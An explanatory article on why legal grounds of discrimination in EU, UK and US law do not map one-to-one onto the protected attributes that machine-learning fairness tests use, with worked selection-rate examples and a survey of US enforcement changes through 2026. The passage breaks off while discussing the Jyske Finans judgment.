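# Legal grounds of discrimination and protected attributes in machine-learning fairness: why they do not match one to one

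## What a legal ground is and what a protected attribute is

Discrimination law forbids employers, landlords, lenders, public bodies and some others to treat people worse for particular reasons, such as sex, religion or disability. Each of these forbidden reasons is a legal ground, which British statutes call a "protected characteristic". Researchers in machine-learning fairness, a branch of computer science, check whether a model gives worse results to some groups than to others. A model here is a program that has learned from past records to score or sort people. The researchers work from a dataset, usually a table with one row per person, and divide the rows by one or more columns, such as sex or race. They call each of these columns a protected attribute.

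Legal grounds and protected attributes overlap so much that people often use one term for the other. A data scientist who knows that the law forbids sex discrimination will compare a model's results across the values in the "sex" column of a file of job applicants and treat the comparison as a finding about sex discrimination. This is sometimes reasonable, but the column and the ground may cover different people, or one may have no counterpart. The test can then pass a model that breaks the law or fail one that complies with it.

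### What a ground does in a discrimination claim

A discrimination claim requires more than unfair treatment. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) breaks the British rule into three elements: a protected context such as employment or housing, a protected characteristic, and prohibited conduct. The nine protected characteristics are sex, race, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Someone who loses a job for a reason outside that list has no claim under this rule but may have other remedies.

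The ground affects what the claimant has to prove, whom the claimant is compared with, and which defences are available. Section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) covers less favourable treatment "because of a protected characteristic", so the claimant has to prove that the ground was the reason for the treatment. The court measures that treatment against the treatment of another person, called the comparator. A woman who complains of sex discrimination compares herself with a man in a similar position, and the man can be hypothetical, since the section refers to how the employer "treats or would treat others". An employer can justify openly age-based treatment as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, a defence that section 13 does not extend to race or sex. Disability protection is mostly one-way, so a person without a disability cannot complain merely because an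 employer treats disabled people better.

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on a legal ground. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire a Roma person. EU and UK law seldom allow a justification. The EU's Racial Equality Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) lets member states permit a difference of treatment in little more than two cases: where a characteristic related to racial or ethnic origin is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, and where a measure compensates for past disadvantage. Motive does not matter. British courts look for the reason behind the treatment, as Sargeant and Magnusson stress, and do not require hostility.

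A rule that looks neutral and applies to everyone is unlawful indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. A minimum height for security guards, for example, shuts out more women than men. To justify it under the directive, the employer must show a legitimate aim and "appropriate and necessary" means of achieving it. The term in the *Equality Act 2010* is "provision, criterion or practice", which can include a model's scoring rule. Claimants in Britain need not show that the rule disadvantages every member of the group, or explain why it disadvantages them.

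Under the directive, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. National rules may accept statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination, according to recital 15.

The closest US counterpart of direct discrimination is disparate treatment, which the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* defines as intentional discrimination, such as when an employer turns a candidate down because of her religion. Few employers admit to this, so the Supreme Court has set out steps for proving it in employment cases. The candidate must first show that she belongs to a protected class, was qualified, and was turned down for a job that stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and the candidate must prove that this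 reason is a pretext.

Disparate impact is the counterpart of indirect discrimination. It covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected class, even if nobody intended the harm. The doctrine grew out of a case about an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. The Supreme Court noted that unequal schooling could explain the racial gap in scores. Here too the burden shifts between the parties. The plaintiff shows a disproportionate difference in selection rates, the employer may give a business justification, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer's aims with less discriminatory effect.

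### How a fairness test works

A fairness test needs far less than a lawsuit does. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi, 2023) describes the usual set-up. Each person in the dataset has ordinary attributes, such as education; protected attributes, such as race or gender; and a true outcome, such as whether they repaid a loan. Each protected attribute usually takes only two values, which split the people into two groups. The tester runs the model and compares its results across the groups.

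Write ŷ for the model's decision, with 1 as the favourable one, y for the true outcome, and g and h for the two groups. Statistical parity asks for equal selection rates, a selection rate being the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

P(ŷ = 1 | g) − P(ŷ = 1 | h) = 0

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome is good, so it compares how often the model recognises merit in each group:

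P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, g) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, h) = 0

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most favoured group, here h:

Impact ratio = P(ŷ = 1 | g) / P(ŷ = 1 | h)

Suppose that 200 people apply for a job and a model draws up the shortlist. Suppose also that the employer knows which applicants could do the job well, although employers rarely learn this about the people they reject.

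| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Shortlisted | 60 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Able to do the job | 72 | 32 |
| Able and shortlisted | 54 | 24 |
| Share of able applicants shortlisted | 75% | 75% |

The selection rates differ by 15 percentage points, so the model fails statistical parity. The impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Yet the model satisfies equal opportunity, because it shortlists three quarters of the able applicants of each sex. The two results differ because 60% of the men in this pool count as able and only 40% of the women. None of the formulas can be used to tell whether that difference is real or comes from the way the employer judged ability.

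US regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for reading the impact ratio. Federal agencies will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The 0.70 above would count as a warning, but not as a finding of discrimination. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. For example, if 6 of 12 male applicants and 3 of 8 female applicants are shortlisted, the ratio is 0.75, and adding one more woman raises it to 1.0. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, and they expressly do not apply to duties under the federal statutes on age and disability, so an auditor who applies the 0.8 threshold to an age column is using it for a ground the guidelines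 do not cover.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt. The legal news service Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, a description that fits the 1978 guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. But agencies cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues on that basis in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act still protects applicants whom AI screening tools unfairly reject.

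Fairness researchers have borrowed much of this legal language and changed its meaning. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, compare the borrowed terms with US law. In machine-learning papers, "discrimination" tends to mean an unjust correlation between a protected column and some result, which an adjustment can remove. The US statutes, on their reading, define it mainly through motive and causation. Researchers use "disparate treatment" to mean any use of the protected column in a decision, while courts look for discriminatory intent, which an algorithm cannot have. Researchers use "disparate impact" to mean any difference in outcomes between groups, but in court such a difference is only the first step in a case. In the example above, the ratio of 0.70 would be enough for a plaintiff to meet that first step, but the employer could still offer a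 justification. Researchers also tend to equate protected classes with minorities, whereas US law on race and gender protects all groups equally, and white men have brought several of the landmark cases.

The point about intent does not carry over well to British law, where direct discrimination depends on the reason for the treatment and requires no bad motive. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore think that computer scientists who learned their law from American papers underestimate the risk of direct discrimination. They also reject the common advice to delete the column for the protected attribute, because a model can still discriminate directly through a feature that corresponds exactly to the protected ground.

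### Five ways the mapping fails

Roy and colleagues note in a footnote that "ground" and "protected attribute" both refer to a criterion such as sex, but that "a 1-1 mapping between these two terms cannot be assumed". Researchers would face this problem even if they used every legal term correctly. In a one-to-one mapping, each ground would correspond to exactly one dataset column, each column would correspond to exactly one ground, and the two would cover the same people. Such a mapping can fail in five ways.

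One attribute can fall under several legal grounds. British law lists pregnancy as a separate ground, and British courts have also treated it as an exact proxy for female sex. A tester who assigns a pregnancy column to only one of these grounds overlooks a possible claim under the other.

One legal ground can need several attributes to represent it. The EU's ban on discrimination by racial or ethnic origin can also cover colour, descent and national origin, as Equinet notes, and a single race column will seldom record all of these. Similarly, under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, treating a woman less favourably because she is breast-feeding counts as sex discrimination, but a column with the values "male" and "female" cannot distinguish women treated this way from other women.

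An attribute used in a fairness test may not correspond to any legal ground. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a lender whose algorithm rejects an applicant for using an Android phone instead of an Apple one. A tester could group applicants by phone and find a large gap in rejection rates. Many people would think the rejection unfair, but British law does not protect spending habits, income or poverty, so the gap alone does not break any rule.

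A legal ground can also have no corresponding attribute in the data. US law forbids disability discrimination, but the law firm Littler reports in *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* that an August 2026 rule ended the collection of disability information from federal contractors' applicants and employees and retired the voluntary self-identification form. A contractor with no other source for that information still has a duty not to discriminate, but it cannot compare selection rates by disability.

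Finally, the same word can cover different people in law and in the data, and age is the simplest example. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, the ground protects people as members of an age group, which can be a single age or any range of ages. Fairness researchers often divide age into just two groups. Roy and colleagues, for example, class everyone as either young or old when they illustrate their argument with Adult, a widely used dataset from the 1994 US census.

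Dividing age only at 40 can hide differences within the older group. If a model selects 40 of 100 applicants under 40 and 38 of 100 applicants aged 40 or over, the impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95, and the model appears to treat the two groups alike. But the 38 older applicants selected could include 36 of the 80 aged 40 to 59 (45%) and only 2 of the 20 aged 60 or over (10%). The oldest applicants would then have an impact ratio of 0.22 measured against the 40-to-59 group. A rejected applicant aged 62 could rely on that comparison in a British claim, although the two-valued age column does not show it.

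### Categories that people impose and traits that people have

Roy and colleagues trace the persistent differences between legal grounds and protected attributes to two ideas of what a category is. On an essentialist view, categories such as sex and race are innate and stable features of a person, and discrimination follows from those differences. On a non-essentialist view, the categories come from how people sort one another, so they depend on context and carry a social ranking.

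EU law leans towards the non-essentialist view. Recital 6 of the Racial Equality Directive rejects theories of separate human races and says that using the term "racial origin" does not imply accepting them. The directive still forbids discrimination on that ground. This is consistent, because a landlord who believes in races can refuse a tenant because of one even if separate races do not exist. Roy and colleagues find the same view in European Court of Justice rulings that protect people who suffer because of their association with a group.

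A dataset can hardly capture this. Each person has one value in the race column, and most fairness methods need that value to stay fixed. Someone whom employers see as foreign in one city and local in another has the same entry in both. Roy and colleagues conclude that machine-learning practice fits the essentialist view more easily. They also cite a warning from critical scholars that fixed categories can reproduce the group differences and hierarchies that fairness work is meant to reduce.

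The contrast is not always so clear. Roy and colleagues concede that essentialist readings persist among judges, citing German case law. They also draw on the legal scholar Xenidis, who reads EU grounds as both recognising the identities people hold and capturing the hierarchies others place them in. A column of self-reported answers may serve the first function tolerably well. In some settings, a tester needs a stable, objective label, as with skin tone in cancer screening.

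The theory also does not account for all five failures. It explains well why "race" is hard to record in a single column and why the same word can refer to different people. But a better idea of what race is would not fix the Android phone case, which falls outside the law because legislators did not list wealth, or the missing disability data, which an agency decided to stop collecting.

### Why testers use the column anyway

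Every formula above compares one group with another, so it needs a column that records which group each person belongs to. If the "sex" column were deleted from the example of the 200 applicants, we would know only that the model shortlisted 88 of them, or 44%. The 15-point gap would still exist, but nobody could calculate it from the remaining data.

For this reason Xiang and Raji urge fairness researchers to make the technical case for relaxing limits on the collection and use of demographic data, and for opening such data to outside auditors. They admit that the argument is much easier to make in mathematics than in law. The EEOC's guidelines already call for employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer lacks these records and has fewer members of a group in the job than the labour market would suggest, agencies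 may infer adverse impact.

US policy is moving in the other direction. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports on workforce make-up that larger employers have filed since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination. Lucas's concern about how employers use the figures is fair to raise under a law that also protects white men, but it does not provide another way to find disparities. The reports are only a partial tool for finding them, since they count people already in a workforce. To calculate a selection rate,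 an auditor also needs to know who applied, which requires the employer's own records.

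## Deciding which legal grounds apply to a decision

Whether a column in a dataset matters legally depends on the decision the model supports. A company might sell one scoring model to employers, lenders and letting agents in Britain and the United States. The columns are the same for every customer, but the prohibited grounds vary by country and use. Before choosing which columns to test, a tester has to determine which jurisdiction's law applies, which sector the decision falls in, and what type of claim a rejected person could bring.

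### Jurisdiction, sector and type of claim

Several layers of law can apply in one place. The EU has four main anti-discrimination directives, but member states can adopt stricter rules (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*). A tester in Germany or Spain therefore has to read the national statute too. US states also add grounds to those in federal law.

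The sector matters because each law protects a given ground only in certain areas of life, known as the law's material scope. EU directives forbid racial discrimination at work and in shops, but they forbid religious discrimination only at work. An online store that charged customers more because of their religion would not break any EU directive on religious discrimination, although it might break national law. In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation to areas such as housing, education and services. The EU treaty requires member states to agree unanimously on such a law, and they had not done so by the end of 2025.

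| Law | Grounds | Scope | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Racial Equality Directive | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, goods and services including housing | Closed |
| EU Employment Equality Directive | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work | Closed |
| EU directives on sex equality (2004 and 2006) | Sex | Work; goods and services, except education, media and advertising | Closed |
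| EU Charter, Article 21 | Sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, opinion, national minority, property, birth, disability, age, sexual orientation | EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law | Open |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | Sex, race, colour, language, religion, opinion, national or social origin, national minority, property, birth, "other status" | Only in connection with another Convention right | Open |
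| UK *Equality Act 2010* | The nine protected characteristics | All nine at work; services omit marriage and civil partnership, and age for under-18s; housing omits marriage and civil partnership, and age | Closed |
| US federal employment statutes | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age from 40, disability, genetic information | Work | Closed |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, use of consumer credit rights | Credit | Closed |
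| US Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, familial status, disability | Sale, rental and financing of housing | Closed |

The open lists name more grounds, but they offer limited help against a private company. A claimant under the Convention complains about a state, though they can argue that the state failed to protect them from a company. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) add in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that national constitutional rules can stop people from relying on Article 14 directly. For most hiring, lending and rental decisions, the tester will work from a closed list.

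The type of claim determines what the tester looks for. For direct discrimination, the tester must check whether the model relies on the ground or on something equivalent to it, while for indirect discrimination the tester compares selection rates. Some grounds support only one type of claim. In Britain, for example, the section on indirect discrimination omits pregnancy and maternity, so a worker harmed by a neutral rule during pregnancy would normally rely on sex.

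The available defences also depend on the ground. Employers can almost never justify direct discrimination, but age is the main exception. The Employment Equality Directive gives examples of what an employer may justify, such as a maximum recruitment age. If a model uses age and produces a gap between age groups, an assessor should therefore examine the employer's reasons more closely than if the model had used ethnic origin and produced the same gap.

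### Marital status in hiring, lending and housing

Whether marital status is a legal ground depends on the sector. Suppose the company's model accepts 300 of 500 married applicants and 225 of 500 unmarried ones. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.75. The table applies these figures to six settings and shows whether marital status is a legal ground in each.

| | US federal law | Britain |
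|---|---|---|
| Hiring | No | Yes, but only for people who are married or in a civil partnership |
| Lending | Yes, for married and unmarried people | No |
| Renting a home | No | No |

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, sex, national origin and religion in US hiring, according to Olson and Savage. An employer that rejects married women but hires married men discriminates by sex, but preferring married people of both sexes does not by itself break Title VII. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) also covers marital status, according to a summary on the legal blog network LexBlog, so applicants could complain if a lender marked them down for being unmarried.

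The Fair Housing Act covers familial status, which sounds similar to marital status but protects households with children under 18. The legal blog Financial Services Perspectives notes that the act applies to financing housing as well as selling and renting it. A mortgage therefore falls under both statutes, and federal law protects an unmarried couple from marital-status discrimination when they borrow to buy a flat but not when they rent one. State law can differ. California, for instance, forbids marital-status discrimination in both employment and housing.

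Britain protects marital status at work but not in lending, the reverse of the US federal position. Even in British hiring, the single applicants who do worse in this example have no claim, because being single is not a protected characteristic. If married applicants did worse instead, they could bring a claim.

General lists of protected attributes can hide these differences. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, compare six human rights instruments with US lending law and EU hiring law. Marital status appears only under US lending, in a column that combines the Fair Housing Act with ECOA. The combined column is adequate for their survey of research datasets, but a landlord's tester who used it as a checklist would test for marital status, which is not a protected ground in federal housing law.

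### Grounds that protect one side only

Most fairness metrics are symmetrical, so a gap counts the same whichever group does worse. But some legal grounds protect only one group, and people outside it have no claim on that ground.

The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 and over. In *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), an employer had agreed to keep future retirees' health benefits only for workers who were then at least 50. Workers in their forties sued, and the Supreme Court held that the statute does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones, even when the younger ones are 40 or over.

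Suppose a hiring model shortlists 30 of 100 applicants under 40 and 40 of 100 applicants aged 40 or over. The younger group has an impact ratio of 0.75, which a test that treats both age groups the same way would flag. A rejected 30-year-old has no age claim under US federal law, but could bring one in Britain, where the employer would have to justify the difference.

The threshold of 40 determines who can sue, but those workers can compare themselves with others who are also 40 or older. In *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996), an employer had replaced a 56-year-old worker with a 40-year-old. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to go ahead, although both men were in the protected group, because the replacement was substantially younger. An age column split at 40 would put both men in the same category and miss the difference between them.

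Under ECOA, a lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system but may not count it against an applicant who is 62 or older. A tester can check this without comparing approval rates, by lowering only the age in an older applicant's file and seeing whether the score rises.

US disability law is one-sided, much like Britain's. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly rules out claims that an employer discriminated against someone for not having a disability. Employers must also make reasonable accommodation for a disabled person, and equal selection rates do not show whether they have done so. A timed online test might pass equal shares of disabled and non-disabled candidates while excluding a blind candidate whose screen reader cannot open it.

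When a legal ground protects only one group, a tester should report the direction of a gap as well as its size, and state which group the law protects.

### US enforcement of disparate impact in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Many have since done so. This matters for testers because most group comparisons measure disparate impact. But agencies are only one source of legal risk. The risk that remains after they withdraw depends on whether disparate impact liability comes from a statute, a court ruling or an agency's own regulation.

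The change goes furthest in programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in these programmes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs can use Title VI only against intentional discrimination, so disparate-impact claims depended on agency regulations that only the agencies could enforce. The Justice Department removed its provisions in December 2025, according to a notice from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026). The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has also issued a final rule (KFF, *HHS's Elimination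 of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Where an agency has repealed its provisions, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI.

In August 2026, HUD proposed to do the same. It argues that a funding recipient may not know about an unintended disparity until it investigates, so the threat of liability pushes it to analyse results by race. HUD says this can lead recipients to balance their results by race, which the Constitution restricts. The concern has some force when an organisation changes decisions to even out the numbers. It is a weaker objection to measuring a gap, because an organisation can look for the cause and replace a badly designed rule without giving anyone a racial preference.

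Disparate impact liability is harder to remove from housing law. In January 2026 HUD proposed withdrawing its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the matter to the courts, though the proposal was not yet final in August. But the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the act itself allows disparate impact claims, as NCSHA, the association of state housing finance agencies, explains in *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. The law firm Nixon Peabody therefore advises housing providers, in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), to keep assessing their policies for discriminatory effects whatever HUD does.

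In employment, workers can still sue over disparate impact because the doctrine is in the statute. The EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the agency had told staff to close pending charges based on disparate impact. In October 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers use arrest and conviction records, but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response. According to the National Law Review, the agency also planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, a step that was projected for November 2026 and would not affect how other agencies apply them.

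The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, but two federal appeals courts, one of them in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), have held that employees can bring these claims and outside applicants cannot. An employer that uses a hiring model can therefore face different age claims in different parts of the country.

Credit is the least settled area. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed the "effects test" from its ECOA regulation and declared that the statute does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer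 Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that the bureau expects lower compliance costs but accepts that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

The legal dispute is over whether ECOA covers disparate impact, which the Supreme Court has not decided. The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the effects-based wording found in other statutes and that the old regulation relied only on legislative history, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently accepted the doctrine for 50 years. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, with the center as counsel (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration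 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

A lender that stopped comparing outcomes because of the CFPB rule would be taking a risk. Its mortgages still fall under the Fair Housing Act, and states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. For a car loan in a state without such rules, a neutral criterion with unequal results now carries much less federal risk, but deliberately scoring people by race or marital status still violates ECOA.

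### Attributes without a legal ground

Models often sort people by features that appear on none of the closed lists. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance if the customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. They also imagine an online store that charges users of one web browser more after discovering that they are less sensitive to price. Pricing can also disadvantage poorer people without anyone selecting for poverty. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites 2012 research on a US online store that charged more in the countryside, where customers had few other shops nearby. Because rural Americans are poorer on average than people in large cities, poorer customers tended to pay more.

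None of these attributes is a legal ground under the EU directives or the *Equality Act 2010*, but the tester still has to check whether the feature disadvantages a group that the law protects. The tutoring company Princeton Review set prices by neighbourhood and charged more in areas where many people of Asian descent lived. Here the tester should measure the effect by ethnic origin, which is the legal ground, and treat the neighbourhood as a possible cause. If no protected group does worse, the apartment rule may be silly or unfair, but it is not indirect discrimination under a closed list.

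Poverty is closer to being a protected ground than browser type is. The EU Charter and the European Convention both list "property" and "social origin", and European guidance includes poverty and homelessness under social origin. ECOA protects people whose income comes from public assistance, but not low earners in general, so a lender faces a claim on this ground for marking down welfare income but not for marking down low wages.

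Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask whether legislators should open the lists of grounds to deal with such cases, and they distinguish three designs. A fully open provision lists no grounds, like Article 20 of the Charter, under which everyone is equal before the law. A fully closed provision lists all its grounds and exceptions. Hybrid provisions fall in between. Article 14 of the Convention, for example, lists some grounds and then adds "other status". The listed grounds guide the courts, since a new ground should resemble them in some relevant way, such as by also reflecting prejudice.

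They object to closed lists mainly because people find ways around them. An employer who does not want staff in religious dress can adopt a neutral dress code and defend it under the looser rules for indirect discrimination. Public bodies have done something similar, for reasons many people would find respectable. Dutch blood banks once excluded sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV, and Dutch equality law had no exception for public health. The Equal Treatment Commission decided that the rule concerned sexual behaviour and not orientation, classified it as indirect discrimination, and accepted the justification. A closed list is meant to provide certainty, but the outcome here depended on how the commission chose to describe the rule.

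The two authors therefore favour an open-ended list of example grounds and an open test of justification. A person could challenge a price based on an apartment number without first showing that it harmed an ethnic group. The company would have to give a reasonable justification, and courts would demand stronger reasons the more the attribute resembled the listed grounds.

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that the law should protect groups created by algorithms. Traditional grounds often concern traits that people cannot change. Wachter argues that people can be similarly unable to leave an algorithmic group, because they cannot see which group a model has put them in and may not understand what defines it. She calls this artificial immutability. For example, people could switch browsers to get a lower price, but only if they knew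 that the browser affected the price.

The idea explains well why this kind of sorting feels unfair, but it is less convincing as a test for new grounds, because immutability does not explain the existing ones. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that universities select for intelligence, which people cannot choose, and that the law protects religion, which people can abandon. They report that scholars usually prefer to ask whether a trait attracts prejudice or marks a vulnerable group. Under that test, poverty might qualify as a ground, but browser use probably would not. If people's main difficulty is that they cannot see the criterion, a duty to disclose it would be a more direct remedy than a new legal ground.

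Opening the list of legal grounds makes the law less certain. A company needs to know in advance which distinctions the law forbids, and courts take years to settle that case by case. Judges might also apply their own biases or spend time on trivial complaints. An open list also gives a tester many more comparisons to make. A dataset with 30 yes-or-no columns gives 30 pairs of groups, and combining the columns two at a time gives another 435 ways to divide people into four groups. If the tester flags every gap so large that it would arise by chance only one time in 20, the 30 simple comparisons alone will produce 1.5 false alarms on average, even with a model that treats everyone alike.

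Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that their system would not offer much certainty and that critics may find it too flexible. The named examples would help a tester decide what to examine first, but not when to stop. Under today's closed lists, the tester can at least finish the legal part of the test. The tester should report a gap between users of different browsers or people with different incomes separately, as a question of fairness or company policy.

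### Legal grounds without data

The opposite problem arises when the law names a ground and the dataset has no column for it. To measure how common this is in research, Simson and colleagues examined 36 tabular datasets that fairness researchers use for classification, and 280 uses of those datasets across 142 publications. They checked which attributes named in anti-discrimination law and human rights instruments appeared in the data, and which ones researchers had treated as protected.

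No dataset contained a column on religion, belief or opinion. Three had a column on disability or health, but none of the surveyed experiments used it as a protected attribute. For this part of the count, Simson and colleagues could rely on only 233 of the 280 uses, because the other papers gave too little information. Data on socioeconomic status was more common, but researchers seldom tested it.

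Privacy law explains some of this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on religion and health, and the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what employers may ask about disability. Simson and colleagues argue that habit matters too, because researchers test new methods on well-known datasets, which contain sex and race. Researchers often have data on wealth as well but use it as an input or as the outcome to predict, so availability is not the whole explanation. The field's most popular task is predicting income from the Adult dataset.

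These figures describe public research datasets. An employer or a lender may hold more data; a personnel department, for example, may know who has asked for an accommodation. But the gap in research still affects that employer, because it will probably use methods that researchers developed and tested on sex and race. A correction that works for two large, stable groups may not work for disability, which covers many conditions that affect people differently and can change over time.

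A test report can mislead readers if it leaves out a ground for which there is no data, such as religion. All the surveyed laws and human rights instruments protect religion in some form, and an employer in Britain, the EU or the United States must not discriminate because of it. If the applicant file has no religion column, a tester might report that the model passed on every available attribute, and a manager could easily take this to mean every legal ground. The report should list religion as a ground that applies but has not been tested. The tester can still look for features that could disadvantage religious applicants, such as a question about availability on Fridays or Saturdays, and ask the employer why the model needs them.

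## Matching data to the grounds of race, ethnic origin, nationality and religion

Datasets record race far more often than religion, but a race column may not match the legal ground of race. EU, British and US law distinguish race, ethnic origin, nationality and religion differently. A personnel file may also record these attributes only through a birthplace, a passport or a box someone ticked on a form.

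### What each legal system covers

The Racial Equality Directive forbids discrimination on grounds of "racial or ethnic origin" but does not define the phrase, as Justesen (2025) points out in training slides on EU equality law. The EU's Court of Justice has had to interpret it, starting from the idea of social groups whose members share traits such as nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. The court also reads the directive alongside the UN convention on racial discrimination.

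The directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality (meaning citizenship), such as a rule that favours citizens over foreigners. Nationality can still serve as evidence of ethnic origin, however. Other EU rules protect citizens of one member state who live or work in another. National law can go further. The Dutch equal treatment act, for example, lists nationality as well as race.

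Under section 9 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. An employer who turns away Polish citizens because of their citizenship therefore discriminates by race. Someone born in Nigeria who now holds only a British passport still has Nigerian national origins. To cover this one ground, a tester would need at least one column each for skin colour, citizenship and origins. The act also allows several racial groups to count as one, so people who are not British can form a group in a claim.

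US employment law lists race, colour and national origin separately. If a manager treats darker-skinned Black employees worse than lighter-skinned ones, the claim concerns colour, and a race column would record both groups the same way. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court defined national origin as the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. The company had refused to hire a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas because it employed only US citizens. More than 96% of the workers in the division where she applied had Mexican ancestry, and the court held that the company had discriminated by citizenship, which the statute does not forbid. Since 1986 a separate immigration statute has banned some citizenship discrimination in hiring.

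In Britain, a nationality column records part of the legal ground of race. In the EU, it is only a clue to ethnic origin, and in the United States, it is mainly relevant to a different statute.

### When birthplace counts as ethnic origin

Country of birth is one of the easiest facts to find in a file, so a tester may want to use it as a proxy for ethnic origin. The main obstacle to this in EU law is the 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Jyske Finans*. Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his partner, who was born in Denmark, applied for a car loan. Their driving licences showed where they were born but not their nationality. The lender asked Huskic for a copy of his passport or residence permit, as it did with anyone born outside the EU and the four countries of the European Free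 Trade Association, but did not ask his partner. A Danish equality board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination. A district court upheld the award but thought the discrimination was direct.

The EU court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. On direct discrimination, it accepted that country of birth might be one sign of ethnic origin, but held that a single criterion cannot determine ethnic origin and that a state cannot be presumed to have only one. On indirect discrimination, it rejected the argument that the rule treated ethnic Danes better whatever Huskic's own origin was. The rule applied to everyone born outside the region, whereas the directive required a disadvantage for people of a particular ethnic origin.

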